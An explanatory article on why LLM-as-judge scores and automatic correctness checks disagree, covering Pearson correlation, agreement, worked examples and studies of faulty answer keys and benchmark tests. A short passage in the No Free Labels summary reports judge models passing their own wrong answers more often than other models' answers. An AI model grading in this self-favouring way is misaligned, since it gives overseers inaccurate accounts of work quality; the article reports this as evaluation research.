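# Why judge-model scores and correctness checks disagree, and what a low correlation between them means

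## Two ways to score the same answer

Researchers who want to know how often a language model is right run it on a set of questions and score every answer. Two scoring methods are common. In the first, researchers instruct another language model, called a *judge model*, to mark the answer. Its mark is a *graded score* if the scale has more than two values, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. The second is a *correctness check*, a fixed rule that returns right or wrong, for instance by comparing the answer with the dataset's reference answer. An answer that passes the check has *behavioural correctness*, whatever score a judge model gives it.

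Both scores are supposed to track correctness, so they should rise and fall together, but sometimes the correlation between them is weak. Whether that means the judge is bad depends on details that aren't clear from the scores' names, starting with what the judge was shown.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge model receives at least the question, the answer and some instructions. The prompt template in *Model Grading*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, also has a slot for a criterion. The criterion can be a *reference answer*, which is the answer the dataset's makers stored as correct, or a looser guideline, such as that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. It can also be missing. A test for sycophancy (telling users what they already believe) often has no true answer to store, so the test's author writes the standard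 into the template instead. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) also uses no reference answer. Its judges saw an instruction, a response and a rubric, which is a written statement of what the marks are for, and had to write feedback before giving an integer from 0 to 4.

A judge model can compare a response with a reference answer if its prompt includes one; otherwise it has to know the answer itself or go by how the response reads. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used both methods in one rubric. Five judges scored the output of an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven metrics, and they saw a reference response only for correctness and completeness. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the references and no dental hygienist had checked them, so the correctness score measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 5's answer.

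*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a software package that attaches confidence scores to model answers, offers four scoring scales: binary (0 or 1), three-valued (0, 0.5 or 1), a five-point Likert scale (0, 0.25 and so on up to 1), and continuous (anything from 0 to 1). In UQLM's three-valued template, 0.5 means "uncertain". In Inspect, UK AISI explains, an answer gets 0.5 when it is close to correct but not entirely right, and only if the user has switched partial credit on. The same number can therefore mean that the judge is unsure of the verdict or that the answer is flawed, and the scores alone don't show which. Judges also sometimes give scores that the scale doesn't allow. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the judges that DeShong and colleagues used, returned a value between the permitted levels in 8% of its scores, and the researchers rounded these to the nearest level.

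Some judges compare answers instead of scoring them. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes pointwise judging, where the model is given a single answer, from pairwise and listwise judging, where it is given several and can rank them or pick the best. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, notes that a judge's output may also include explanations and suggestions for improvement. Pointwise scores are the most convenient to compare with a correctness check because each answer gets its own number.

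### What a correctness check does

The simplest check is a string match. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* includes the source code for one that, by default, converts the answer and the target to lower case and returns "correct" if the answer contains the target. If the target is "Paris", the answer "It certainly isn't Paris" would pass. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists stricter versions that require the target to appear at the end of the output or to match the whole output. It also lists a mathematical scorer that checks whether expressions are equivalent, so a correct fraction does not fail because of how the model typeset it.

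The usual way to check computer code is to run it against a test suite and see whether it passes. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) compares this kind of check with a judge's grades. For 83 programming problems, models wrote a solution plan in prose and then the code. A judge graded the plans and a test suite passed or failed the code, so the two scores were for different texts. The researchers then correlated the scores. For every model, the judge's overall verdict on whether the algorithm was correct correlated with passing more strongly and consistently than any other item in its rubric.

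When a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, the check can inspect the state of its environment afterwards. UK AISI's *Scoring* mentions scorers that examine the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works. If the task was to cancel a booking, such a check tests whether the booking is still in the database, regardless of what the agent says it did.

The last kind of check also uses a judge model, but for a narrower job. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A grader model receives the question, the stored answer and the new answer, and grades the new answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Many people would call the result "accuracy" and forget that a language model produced it. This check is also less fixed than a string match. UK AISI warns that a grader on its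 provider's default settings often samples with some randomness, so its grades for borderline answers can change from run to run.

The same judge can therefore supply both the graded score and the correctness verdict. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge reads the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and awards up to 100 points. The benchmark then counts 50 points or more as a pass, following the convention of the German state examination, so one judge call produces both results. UQLM lets users tune a combination of scorers against an answer key. If they supply no grading function, the model that wrote the answers also grades them against the key. In the sample code that Bouchard and colleagues print, that model is also one of the scorers, and it scores the answers without seeing the key. A correlation between those scores and grades would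 compare the same model under two prompts.

The *gold label* is the verdict that people treat as true when they test a judge or a check. It may come from human experts, a stored answer, or sometimes another model. Calling it gold means that the tester has decided to trust its source, and that decision can be mistaken.

### Hedges, abstentions and partly correct answers

The two scorers mostly agree on answers that are plainly right or plainly wrong. Suppose the question is who first reached the summit of Everest and in which year, and the stored answer is Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, 1953.

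- "Hillary and Tenzing, I think in 1953" is a *hedged answer*. It commits to a content and expresses doubt about it.
- "I don't know" is an *abstention*. It gives no answer.
- "Hillary and Tenzing, in 1954" is a *partly correct answer*. Some of the required parts are right and another is wrong. Leaving the year out would have the same effect.

Some published definitions are broader. The judge prompts in *Jagged Judges* (2026) count an answer as hedged if it includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, so even a confident essay that presents the other side fairly would count. The line between hedging and abstention is also less clear than the examples suggest. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, counts "around 100k" as not attempted when the stored answer is 120k. But the original grader's instructions, reprinted in *Seeking and Updating with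 Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), accept a reply that names the right people and adds that the speaker is not sure.

### Correlation and agreement

The usual summary of how two scorers relate is Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$. Take how far an answer's mark lies above or below the first scorer's average, do the same for the second scorer, and multiply the two deviations. Add up these products over all the answers. The sum is large and positive when the answers that one scorer puts above its average are also the ones that the other puts above its own. Dividing by the spread of both sets of marks brings the result between −1 and 1:

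$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two marks for answer $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The same formula works if one scorer is a check that returns only 0 or 1. If a scorer gives every answer the same mark, the marks have zero spread and $r$ is undefined. A common variant, Spearman's coefficient, applies the formula to the ranks of the marks.

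Only deviations from each scorer's own average enter the formula, so $r$ is blind to differences in level. Four answers are enough to see it:

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, and the deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for both scorers. The products of the paired deviations add up to 5, each sum of squares is also 5, and $r$ = 5/5 = 1. Yet the scorers never give the same mark, so their *agreement*, the share of answers on which they give the same verdict, is zero. A judge that gives 5 to every correct answer and 4 to every wrong one also has a perfect correlation with a correctness check, but a user who accepts every answer marked 4 or higher will accept all the wrong ones.

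Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected to using $r$ to show that a new medical instrument could replace an old one. Points on any straight line give $r$ = 1, but two instruments agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. They tested two meters for the speed at which people breathe out on 17 people and found a correlation of 0.94. On readings that averaged about 450 litres a minute, the meters could still differ by nearly 80 in either direction, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use. Those differences were scatter. A constant shift is even easier to miss because it doesn't lower $r$ at all. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart monitor that always reads 10 beats too high and correlates perfectly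 with an accurate one.

Judge models show shifts of this kind. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges marked the same 2,070 agent runs. Their marks correlated strongly on two metrics, but one judge gave higher marks than the other on the first metric and lower marks on the second. A shift and a weak correlation can also occur together. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared a small judge, LLaMA-3-8B, with human ratings. The correlation was $r$ = 0.275, and the judge's marks were on average 23 points higher than the human ratings. Subtracting 23 from every mark would remove the average excess but leave $r$ unchanged.

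So a high correlation with human marks does not guarantee close agreement with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 or more with human marks. Only 27 of those also passed a test on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

Two judges can agree often even when their scores correlate only moderately. In the dental study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed exactly on correctness for 44% of the responses and on relevance for 92%, yet their Spearman correlations were nearly equal, at 0.58 for correctness and 0.56 for relevance. Almost every response got the top mark for relevance, which makes exact matches likely and, as DeShong and colleagues note, lowers a rank correlation.

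### One hundred invented answers

In this made-up example, a judge scores 100 answers from 1 to 5, and a correctness check marks each one as a pass (1) or a fail (0). Sixty answers are clearly right. Twenty are right but hedged, and the judge gives them a 3. Ten are partly right, and the judge also gives them a 3, but the check fails them. The last ten are wrong but fluent, and the judge gives them a 4.

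The judge's average is (60 × 5 + 20 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 4.3. The check's average is 0.8, which is also the *base rate*, the share of answers in the sample that are correct. The deviations follow:

| Answers | Number | Judge | Check | Judge − 4.3 | Check − 0.8 | Product × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly right | 60 | 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Right but hedged | 20 | 3 | 1 | −1.3 | 0.2 | −5.2 |
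| Partly right | 10 | 3 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.8 | 10.4 |
| Wrong but fluent | 10 | 4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 2.4 |

The last column adds up to 16, the top of the fraction. For the bottom, square the deviations and weight them by the number of answers. The judge's squares add up to 29.4 + 33.8 + 16.9 + 0.9 = 81, with a square root of 9. The check's add up to 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 16, with a square root of 4. Hence

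$$r = \frac{16}{9 \times 4} \approx 0.44$$

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated judges with human experts. The coefficients ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Most people would call 0.44 disappointing next to those figures, although the comparison is loose because expert ratings are not a right-or-wrong check.

Measuring agreement between the judge and the check requires a pass mark for the judge's scores. With a pass mark of 4, they agree on 70 answers. The judge passes 10 of the 20 answers that the check fails, a *false-accept rate* of 50%, and fails 20 of the 80 that the check passes, a *false-reject rate* of 25%. With a pass mark of 5, they agree on 80 answers. With a pass mark of 3, they also agree on 80, although the judge passes every answer. The correlation is 0.44 in all three cases because it is calculated from the judge's scores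 before a pass mark is applied.

The correlation of 0.44 could have four explanations. The judge may be making mistakes, marking down correct answers that sound unsure and rewarding wrong ones that sound good. The check may be making mistakes, failing answers that should pass or passing some that should fail. Both may be accurate but measure different properties, with the check measuring whether the content is right and the judge measuring something broader, such as how far a user could rely on the answer. Or the correlation may be low for statistical reasons, for example because four out of five answers in the sample are correct and most of the marks are bunched at the top.

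## Which signal to trust when they disagree

When a judge model and a correctness check correlate weakly, the check may be at fault, even though a fixed rule seems more trustworthy than a language model's opinion. Researchers who reviewed checks' verdicts by hand have found that some checks fail correct answers very often, and more often than a good judge does.

### The case for the check

A judge model's verdict on correctness is only a guess if the model has no reference answer and can't produce the right one itself. A check against a sound answer key involves no such guessing. On this view, the judge is wrong whenever it disagrees with the check.

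Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a judge model depends on having the correct answer. They built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 new business and finance questions with full solutions, all written by finance professionals. Each question and its solution took about an hour to write and verify. One question asks how the payments on a two-year telephone lease affect a company's 2023 accounts, and the solution includes an expense of $7,875. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the older MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models. Each of the 1,200 responses got three human verdicts. The graders had a correct solution in front of them and were told to fail a response if any part of it was wrong. The analysis leaves out the 14% of responses on which they reached no clear verdict.

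Five of the six models then acted as judges, marking the same responses as correct or incorrect with either no reference answer, an unverified reference they had written themselves, or the human-written reference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), separately for the questions it had got right and wrong when it took the test itself.

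| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
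| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa with the experts was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human-written one. The margins of error are wide (about ±0.14 on each figure) but far too small to explain that gap, and all five judges show the same pattern. A reference the judge wrote itself helped little on these questions, presumably because it repeated the judge's mistake. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o did without one.

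Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who had written it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had confirmed were correct, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately edited to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. That gap was largest when the judges had no reference or only a reference they had written themselves.

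GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models, answered only 68% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly, so without a reference it would have been an unreliable judge for about a third of them. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current judge could probably answer many more. The problem would then return on the harder benchmarks that people use to test the newest models.

A newer judge can also do badly on material that looks easy. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMN Bot, an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing an exam. It runs on a small language model that looks up passages from the policy documents. Three people and a judge, GPT-5.4, scored its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. For correctness, the people's scores averaged 1.240 and the judge's averaged 1.442. The judge matched the human consensus on only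 18 of the 43 answers, with a kappa of 0.144. The three people were unanimous on 56% of the answers, but kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.60, so the judge agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other.

The same judge, with the same instructions, agreed more closely with people on answers from another set-up of the same small model, which ran at full numerical precision on a hosted service. There it matched them on 30 of 43 answers, with a kappa of 0.463. Farinas and colleagues conclude that the earlier low figure does not prove the judge unreliable, and they suspect that agreement rises with the quality of the answers. If so, the judge would be least accurate on weak answers, which are the ones it most needs to catch. People rated the hosted set-up's answers as clearly more correct, but the judge's scores showed a much smaller improvement. A university that relied on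 the judge would therefore have underestimated how much accuracy it lost by using the cheaper set-up. However, the sample was small, and the two set-ups differed in software and provider as well as precision, so the cause of the change in kappa is uncertain.

Both studies are good evidence that judges make mistakes about correctness, but not that an automatic check makes fewer. Both compared judges with human graders, who for BFF-Bench were professionals with a verified solution and time to look things up. The results support trusting an automatic check only if it is about as good as those graders, and *No Free Labels* gives some reason to doubt that. Krumdick and colleagues also tested automatic scoring methods, such as word overlap with the human-written reference, on pairs of responses in which only one was correct. Some judges without a reference did no better than these methods at picking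 the correct response, but with a human-written reference even the worst judge beat all of them. Answer keys can also be faulty. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's stored reference answers for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, so they had to correct the key before using it.

### The case against the check

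Even with a perfect answer key, a check can fail a correct answer because of how the model phrased it. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on four reading-comprehension datasets, where a model answers questions about a passage. Researchers normally score these datasets by exact match, which requires the answer to match the stored one exactly, or by F1, which measures how much their words overlap. For one question that asks for an agency's name, the stored answer is "EPA" and a model wrote "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". The model's answer is correct, but exact match fails it and F1 gives it 0.4 out of 1.

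Eight models answered the questions. For a sample of 200 questions, two of the authors labelled all the answers by hand. They discarded 39 questions because the stored answer was itself wrong, which left 1,288 answers. They then correlated each scoring method with the human labels, averaging over the eight models:

| Scoring method | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
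| F1, with a pass mark of 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Judge: Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

The weakest judge did better than either traditional score. For one of the eight models, exact match did not pass a single answer in the sample, so that model's correlation was undefined and the average excludes it. Ho and colleagues explain that exact match often fails answers when the stored answer is a bare number such as 93.5 and the model writes 93.5%. On DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, one model's accuracy was 0.1% under exact match and rose to 60.6% when the Qwen judge reviewed the answers that exact match had failed.

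Suppose a researcher has no human labels and correlates the Qwen judge with exact match. If the two scorers make their mistakes independently, the expected correlation is the product of their correlations with the truth, 0.85 × 0.22, or about 0.19. The researcher would probably discard the judge. But even a perfect judge would reach only 0.22, so almost all of the shortfall from 1 comes from exact match.

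The judges in this comparison had an easy task, since their prompts included the stored answer, the passage and an instruction to accept valid alternatives. Judges in *No Free Labels* also did well under these conditions. The comparison also used exact match, the strictest check anyone would use. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested a more lenient check that passes any response containing a stored answer, much like the default string match in UK AISI's software. It still severely underestimated the models' accuracy, because a response that contains "atomic bomb" does not match a stored "nuclear weapon". On three of the paper's datasets (AmbigQA, HotpotQA and NQ-Open), the check's kappa with the majority verdict of three human graders was between 0.37 and 0.61, compared with 0.73 to 0.97 for individual judges given the stored answer. When the lenient match did pass an answer, the human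 graders usually agreed, so a pass from such a check is good evidence that the answer is correct. A fail is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, because most of the check's errors are correct answers that it fails.

Software tests look like a sturdier check because they run the code instead of comparing strings. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model is given the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes every hidden test, including some that the original code fails. Software engineers screened the problems in 2024, with three of them reviewing each candidate.

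The benchmark still had serious faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. The audit covered 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems and left out the other 362, so the 82 faulty problems it found are about 16% of the whole benchmark.

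Even 16% may matter a lot in a comparison of the tests with a judge, because the faults are probably concentrated in the problems that models fail. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If many of those are on faulty problems, the tests could be wrong about a large share of the fixes they reject from a strong model, and a judge that passed those fixes would look far too generous.

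The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that passed only solutions written in a particular way. In a problem from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses a different name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't specified in the description. For example, the tests for a problem from the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, but only one of them is in the description.

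Some models passed such tests because they had seen the original fix in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A judge that read only the description and the fix would have had no reason to prefer this solution to one without the parameter.

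OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. A separate review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

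While some faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict, others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%. If the tests pass an incomplete fix and a judge fails it, the judge is right.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, shares its view of the older benchmark, labeling it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. A bigger limitation is that the audits compared the tests with engineers, not with a judge model, so they establish that the tests make mistakes but not that a judge would have made fewer. A judge that only reads a fix could easily miss a bug that shows up as soon as the code runs.

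### Judges can be too strict as well

Some judges are too generous, like GPT-5.4 in the exam-policy study, but judges can also fail correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that people in South Korea had put to the National Fire Agency about fire-safety law, and used the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o wrote answers to the questions and then judged them, with instructions to pass an answer if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". Two of the authors also rated the answers by hand. The table gives the results as percentages of all answers.

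| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. The people considered 72% of the answers correct and 28% incorrect, so the judge's false-reject rate was 15% and its false-accept rate was about 3%. Overall agreement was 88.3%, and the correlation works out at about 0.76. The judge was grading its own answers, so a bias toward its own work would have led it to wrongly pass answers rather than wrongly fail them.

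Chae and colleagues trace most of the wrongly failed answers to the official replies, which were sometimes very short. The judge treated the reply as the complete truth and marked answers down for including more detail than the reply did. It could also fail an accurate answer that was less specific than the reply, even though a person would have accepted it. The few answers it wrongly passed were general ones that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

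So a reference answer can prevent one kind of mistake and cause another. In *No Free Labels*, judges without a reference could not recognise right answers to questions they couldn't solve. Here the judge had a reference but followed it too literally, and marked answers wrong for differing from the key when they did not contradict it.

The same judge could also look strict or lenient depending on the rule the human graders follow. The graders of BFF-Bench had to fail a response for any error, so a judge that overlooks small errors will seem lenient. The graders of the fire-safety answers accepted some that were correct but underspecified, so a judge that requires complete answers will seem strict.

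### Errors that both scorers share

The mistakes described so far all lower the correlation. Mistakes that the judge and the check share raise it, because the two then agree on wrong scores. For example, if an answer key contains a wrong answer, the check will fail every response that gives the right one. A judge with the same key in its prompt may fail those responses too, as the judges in *No Free Labels* often did when they received an altered reference.

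Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found a less obvious shared cause than a faulty key: answer length. They studied uncertainty scores, which are meant to show how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Researchers test such a score by comparing it with a correctness check. They usually measure the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This measure differs from $r$, but it also shows how well a score lines up with a check.

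One common uncertainty score is based on the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each word or word fragment in its answer. Each probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and long answers count as more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a common correctness check, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is short, every extra word lowers the score, so long answers are also more likely to fail. A long but correct answer therefore tends to get both a high uncertainty score and a "fail". When the two are compared, this counts as a success for the uncertainty score, even though the answer was right.

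Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores against seven correctness checks, on four datasets and with four models. They also included a baseline that measured uncertainty only by the length of the answer. This baseline was competitive with the real methods under the checks based on word overlap, but came last when a judge model marked the answers. Four people had labelled 450 of the answers, and their labels suggest that the judge's result is more reliable. The judge's kappa with these labels was between 0.80 and 0.85, about as high as the people's agreement with each other. ROUGE-L with a pass mark of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used, had a kappa of 0 with the same labels.

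They also proved that the effect depends on whether the check's errors are related to the uncertainty score. Unrelated errors add noise and at worst pull the result towards 0.5, without favouring any particular method. If the errors are related to the score, they can bias the result up or down.

The same argument applies if a judge's graded score replaces the uncertainty score. Suppose there are 100 answers, half short and half long, and half of each group is correct. If a judge and a check both pass every short answer and fail every long one, they would have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with the truth. If the judge instead passed every long answer and failed every short one, its correlation with the check would be −1, although neither scorer would be any less accurate than before. Real biases are milder, but they also raise the correlation when the two scorers share them and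 lower it when they are opposite.

Length is easy to measure, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that word choice or writing style could have the same effect when the uncertainty score comes from the model's own expressions of doubt and a judge decides what is correct. In the preprint of their paper, they also expect a language model's errors to coincide and inflate the result if it both helps to produce the uncertainty score and judges correctness, though not by much if the judge rarely errs. UQLM's sample code has this weakness because the model that scores the answers also grades them against the key.

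### What each side has to show

A correlation treats its two scorers alike, so it can't identify the one at fault. Take 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. Suppose that the judge gets every one right, while the check fails all 20 wrong answers but also half of the correct ones. Both scorers pass 40 answers, both fail 20, and on the remaining 40 they disagree. In the formula for $r$, the products of the deviations add up to 8, and the sums of squares are 16 for the judge and 24 for the check:

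$$r = \frac{8}{\sqrt{16 \times 24}} \approx 0.41$$

If instead the check is perfect and the judge fails half of the correct answers, the correlation is still 0.41. The pass rates show which scorer is stricter, since one passes 80 answers and the other 40, but the stricter one is wrong in both cases. If only 40 of the answers had been correct, the stricter scorer would have been the one without errors.

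Someone who blames the judge needs evidence that the check is right on the disputed answers, and that evidence has to come from a person or method that relies on neither scorer. The check's good record on the whole benchmark is not enough, because the disputed answers are not typical. They may well include most of the unusual phrasings and half-right solutions that a fixed rule handles worst.

Someone who blames the check needs the same kind of verdicts to favor the judge instead. A list of faulty tests isn't enough evidence, because the judge may have failed the same good solutions or passed bad ones that the tests caught. Ho and colleagues could argue for judges on reading comprehension because they had human labels for the same answers that the judge and exact match had scored. The SWE-bench audits include no such comparison for judges.

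Some of the answers that the judge and the check agree on also need independent verdicts, because any errors the two share would be among those answers. The graders need a rule for what counts as correct before they begin. In the exam-policy study, the three people often split between a 1 and a 2 for correctness on the same answer. When careful readers disagree like this, the judge and the check may disagree without either being wrong, because they may be measuring different things.

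## The view that the two signals measure different properties

A correctness check measures whether an answer is right, while a graded score often measures how good it is. An answer can be right but so badly organised that readers miss the point, or clear and thorough but wrong in its final figure. On this view, a weak correlation between the two scores is not alarming, because both can be accurate.

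The view is easier to accept when the judge's prompt asks for something broad, such as overall quality, than when it asks for correctness. But even "correctness" can mean different things to different people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judge models with human raters who had used the same written rubrics. The judges matched the raters most closely where the rubric described something visible in the text. They matched less closely, and all erred in the same direction, where a mark's meaning seemed to depend on marking habits that the rubric left out, such as judging a language learner's essay against other learners' essays. The paper lists other possible causes, including a tendency among judges to avoid top marks, and its data can't separate them.

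### Code that passes and code that people accept

The clearest evidence that correctness and quality differ comes from software, where a project's maintainers decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to merge into its code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written fixes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided the merge rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistency among reviewers.

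After this adjustment, the models' average test pass rate was still 24.2 percentage points higher than their average merge rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. Maintainers would still have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

Only part of this gap supports the view that the tests and the maintainers measure different properties. Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to cover. They rejected others for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, and in those cases the tests had passed faulty work. The comparison between models is better evidence. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

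Current models with better instructions might do better, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each model had one attempt with no reviewer feedback. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. It checked 31 such fixes, for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit found far more tests that were too strict, but it covered problems that a model often failed. OpenAI says developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution.

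Two verdicts that differ in this way can correlate weakly even when both are correct. Suppose 80 out of 100 fixes pass a sound set of tests, and careful maintainers would merge 20 of those 80 and none of the 20 that fail. The correlation between passing and merging is then 0.25.

### Explanations that read well and do not help

A text can also score well on quality without helping anyone do anything. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues call this the Quality-Usefulness Gap in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). They used SHAP to calculate how much each input raised or lowered a program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these figures into short written explanations. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

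The new study tested whether such explanations help a reader, with the same two language models serving as the reader. It used 60 weeks of data and five experiments totaling 2,730 judgments. The models did each task with and without the written explanation. They were always given the forecast and its inputs, and usually the SHAP figures.

| Reader's task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
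|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast made from corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

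The only statistically significant effect on accuracy is in the last row. For these forecasts, the researchers had made the previous weeks' figures too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. The explanations accurately described how the program had used the false figures but did not mention that the figures were odd. Readers who saw the explanations caught half as many bad forecasts as readers who did not. In the placebo experiment, some readers got an explanation written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as readers with the real explanation or with none.

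The harm in the last row is better established than the lack of benefit on the other tasks, where the margins of error are wide enough to include a modest improvement. Lukassen and colleagues also argue that any text, relevant or not, makes readers more confident. In the placebo experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one, but the rise with the wrong explanation just missed statistical significance.

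The study has two larger limits. Its readers were language models, and people might react differently. The researchers also kept the quality of the explanations high throughout, so the study shows that a pipeline with high quality scores can produce text that doesn't help, but it gives no correlation between quality and usefulness.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Quality and correctness can differ, but that doesn't establish that a particular judge measures either of them. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the word *construct* for an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers postulate to explain how people do on a test. No single observation settles how anxious someone is, so researchers have to show that test scores relate to other things as their theory of anxiety predicts.

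The quality of an answer is a construct in this sense, but behavioural correctness is not, because it is defined as the result of the check. Whether an answer that passes the check is actually correct is still a question about a construct.

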